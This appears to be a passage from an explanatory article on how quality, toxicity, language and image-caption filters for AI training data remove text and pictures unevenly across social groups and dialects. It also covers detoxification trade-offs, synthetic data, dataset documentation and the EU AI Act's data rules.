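Suppose one school is in the country and another is in a city, in an area where house prices are four times as high and the share of graduates is 34 percentage points higher. The city school's article would be expected to score about 11 points higher. If the rural school's article scores 50% and the city school's scores 61%, their chances of getting into the training data are 2.6% and 5.2%, so the city school's article is twice as likely to be included.

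Developers might accept this if the score measured something valuable, such as accuracy, but Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites. On 12,100 essays from an English test, the score correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student answered. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction. The classifier had mostly learned which topics and styles are common in its reference texts.

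Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *AboutMe*, using 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. In one test, each classifier removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. The GPT-3 version removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages. When it kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A page's topic usually affected filtering more than where its owner lived.

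The researchers expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but nearly every filter kept more of the individuals' pages. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy, so the pattern among American schools does not simply extend to countries.

Language detectors disadvantaged some regions. Among pages that one detector had already rated as English, another was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as a page linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages had a translation next to the English text, and others contained local names that the detector mistook for another language.

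Different kinds of filter can also have opposite effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed from about 100,000 English web pages. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
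|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more mentions of women than of men, while the quality classifiers did the reverse. Some of the removal of women was intended, since the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences flagged by the harm filters was pornographic actor. The quality classifiers were also poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic.

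### Comparing pictures with their captions

Image datasets need a different method, because much of the text attached to web pictures does not describe them. Software collects each picture with its alternative text, which a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. The usual filter uses the image-text model CLIP to turn both into vectors and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. LAION-400M, the dataset in which crime words were disproportionately associated with some groups, used a threshold of 0.3.

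In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from the CommonPool collection and kept the best-matching 30%. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text. English captions passed 48% of the time, which would raise their share of the collection from 35.5% to about 57%.

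The filter also widened the gap between the numbers of men and women pictured. In 11,000 pictures with a single face, a commercial tool labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter kept roughly 25% of the pictures of women and 29% of those of men. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already smaller lost a larger share of its pictures.

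That description does not fit every group. When the researchers sorted faces by their resemblance to people of known race, pictures in the Asian group passed the filter least often, but those in the much larger White group passed less often than those in the Black and Latino groups. All these labels are guesses from appearance. The study also leaves two explanations open. CLIP may treat similar pictures differently, or some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions. The dataset ends up with the same contents either way, but the fix would differ.

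### Filters in recent corpora

Newer text corpora, such as FineWeb, combine several of these methods. FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's makers removed adult sites by web address, kept pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and applied rules about repetition and layout. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, they had the language model Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on those ratings, and kept 1.3 trillion tokens.

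Developers filter data this way because it improves results on the tests they care about. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on DCLM, another filtered corpus with more conversational text. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on school-style questions and the DCLM models did better on common-sense ones, so the team used a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

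Neither contains much African American English. Deas and colleagues counted the pages that their software assigned to it:

| Corpus | Share of pages labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share of pages labelled African American English is about one-thirtieth as large in FineWeb-Edu as in FineWeb, so a page with this label was roughly 30 times less likely than an average page to pass the educational filter. The labelling software makes mistakes, so the exact figures are doubtful. But Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters directly, and 13 gave lower scores to pages labelled African American English than to pages labelled White mainstream English.

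Keeping more of these pages would not necessarily represent the speakers better. The native speakers thought that about half of the C4 pages with features of the dialect were probably not written by someone who spoke it. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations above song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. A developer who wants them would have to collect them, with the speakers' consent.

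In a more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English web text and had two linguistics students judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged for removal. That figure probably overstates the error rate across the whole corpus, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

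The audit also looked at 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. These percentages don't measure how often filters remove text about transgender people overall, because the comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged.

### What filtering does to a model

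In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues trained models on C4 after removing pages that a toxicity classifier scored highly. The models' output scored lower on automatic measures of toxicity, but the models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After strong filtering, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining toxic labels, so further gains on the automatic score may not mean much.

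In the same year, Albert Xu and colleagues found a similar harm in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They detoxified GPT-2 with several methods, which made the model worse, especially on African American English and text that mentioned minorities. They traced this to the datasets used to define toxicity, which label minority dialects and identity words as toxic too often. A method that learns from those labels steers the model away from language used by or about minorities, as well as from abuse.

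Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested the trade-off more broadly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) by training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Filtering out toxic text reduced toxic output but made the models worse at many tasks, including recognising toxic text. Filtering out low-quality text improved performance on most tasks but increased toxic output. A company building a content moderation tool might therefore keep toxic text that a company building a children's tutor would filter out.

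These studies measure toxicity, which is only loosely related to bias in predictions. A model can learn from polite text to associate engineers with men, or a dialect with low-prestige jobs, without producing toxic language. Kshitish Ghate and colleagues came closer to measuring such associations in a 2025 comparison of 131 CLIP models. A model's training dataset predicted its social biases far better than its design did. Models trained on the datasets with the most sophisticated filters, which developers had tuned for performance, tended to show more bias. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the filters caused this, but it doesn't support the idea that "cleaner" data are fairer.

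### Can later training remove the bias instead?

Developers could avoid these drawbacks of filtering by leaving the text in and correcting the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, training models with about a billion parameters on different proportions of toxic and clean text. More toxic text made the uncorrected models more toxic, but it also made toxicity more distinct from other concepts in their internal numbers. A correction that shifts those numbers while the model is writing could then reduce toxicity with less harm to its other abilities. After that correction, the models trained on some toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than those trained only on clean text.

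The finding suggests that judging a dataset without considering later training can be misleading. It is less useful to someone who releases a model's weights, because a user may skip the correction and get the more toxic version. It also doesn't show that social biases behave the same way. Toxicity may be fairly easy for a model to separate from other concepts, while the link between a name and a job is spread over many ordinary sentences.

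Other evidence suggests that later training often leaves earlier associations in place. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on cleaner text made a model less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that it could still do so in response to a prompt. Training on human feedback also did not remove the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. They swapped two models' post-training data, then tested the models for human-like reasoning errors, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same post-training data. This is good causal evidence about where such errors come from, though they are not social biases.

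Post-training does have some effect, however, and may explain why some hiring tests found models favouring Black candidates and women. If so, it can reverse a bias that developers test for without changing a related bias that they don't test for.

### Replacing web text with generated text

Some developers try to avoid the web's problems by having a language model write part of the training data, which lets them choose the topics, tone and mix of people. But that model also learned from the web, and its text may have less variety than its source, as Stable Diffusion's pictures of Indian cars did. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when models train on other models' output over several generations, rare cases disappear first. This loss would most affect people whose language or circumstances are already uncommon in the data.

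Checking the generated text for offensive statements is not enough. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that generated data can pass on a bias against a group even if no example mentions that group.

A more cautious policy is to generate text only from known sources. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe training data for a Dutch language model. They accepted machine translations of real speech and sentences made from a database of facts, but rejected articles that a language model had written from its own knowledge. The accepted translations and sentences make up about a fifth of the Dutch text. This policy makes errors easier to trace, although the translation software may still have its own biases.

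### What datasheets record

Filters are easier to correct when other people know about them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet explains why the dataset exists, who paid for it, whom it includes, what is missing, how its makers collected and cleaned it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid.

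A web corpus has no list of participants, so some of those questions have no answer. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. Their audit of C4 shows why the source of the text matters. Half of the pages came from computers in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, although some Indian sites may be hosted in the United States. Of the three items, developers most often leave out what the filters removed, and without that information nobody could have measured the blocklist's effect.

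Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems, and those who read a datasheet raised the problems earlier and more often. But the engineers were thinking aloud in an exercise, not deciding whether to release a product.

Documentation is often incomplete. Xinyu Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face in 2024. Every recommended section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on social impact, biases and limitations tended to have the least content. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 reports on language models and found that documentation had become less informative over time. Recent reports often followed the recommended templates but described their filters in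 only a sentence or two, and most developers did not release the code or data that others would need to check them.

The Dutch project shows how documentation can affect a dataset while there is still time to change it. Before van Oort and colleagues filtered each collection, staff looked at examples close to the cut-offs. If a language detector rated a dialect as "less Dutch", for instance, they could adjust the threshold for that collection and keep the dialect. They also recorded a risk level for each collection, and the model generally trains less often on the riskier ones. They kept old archives with a lot of harmful language for their historical value, and warned users about the language. They have not reported whether any of this made the model less biased.

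### The European Union's data duty

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into law for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider the place and setting where people will use the system. A model trained on American patients could therefore fail to meet the requirements in a Portuguese hospital, even if its data were excellent by American standards.

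The article also requires developers to keep track of where data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them, and to state what the data are supposed to measure. They must look for gaps and for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps against them. The law specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as predictive policing can. As adopted in 2024, the article also allows developers to use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias and they meet further conditions. Without that exception, a developer might be unable to calculate error rates by ethnic group.

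Article 10 sets no numerical standard for bias. Even if Amsterdam's officials had documented their data thoroughly, tested for bias and reweighted the examples, they would still have had to choose which measure of fairness to satisfy. The article also doesn't apply directly to every web corpus. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content, but this duty doesn't require them to show that the content is representative.

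The high-risk duties have not taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. No developer has had to comply with the duty yet, so nobody can measure whether it improves datasets.
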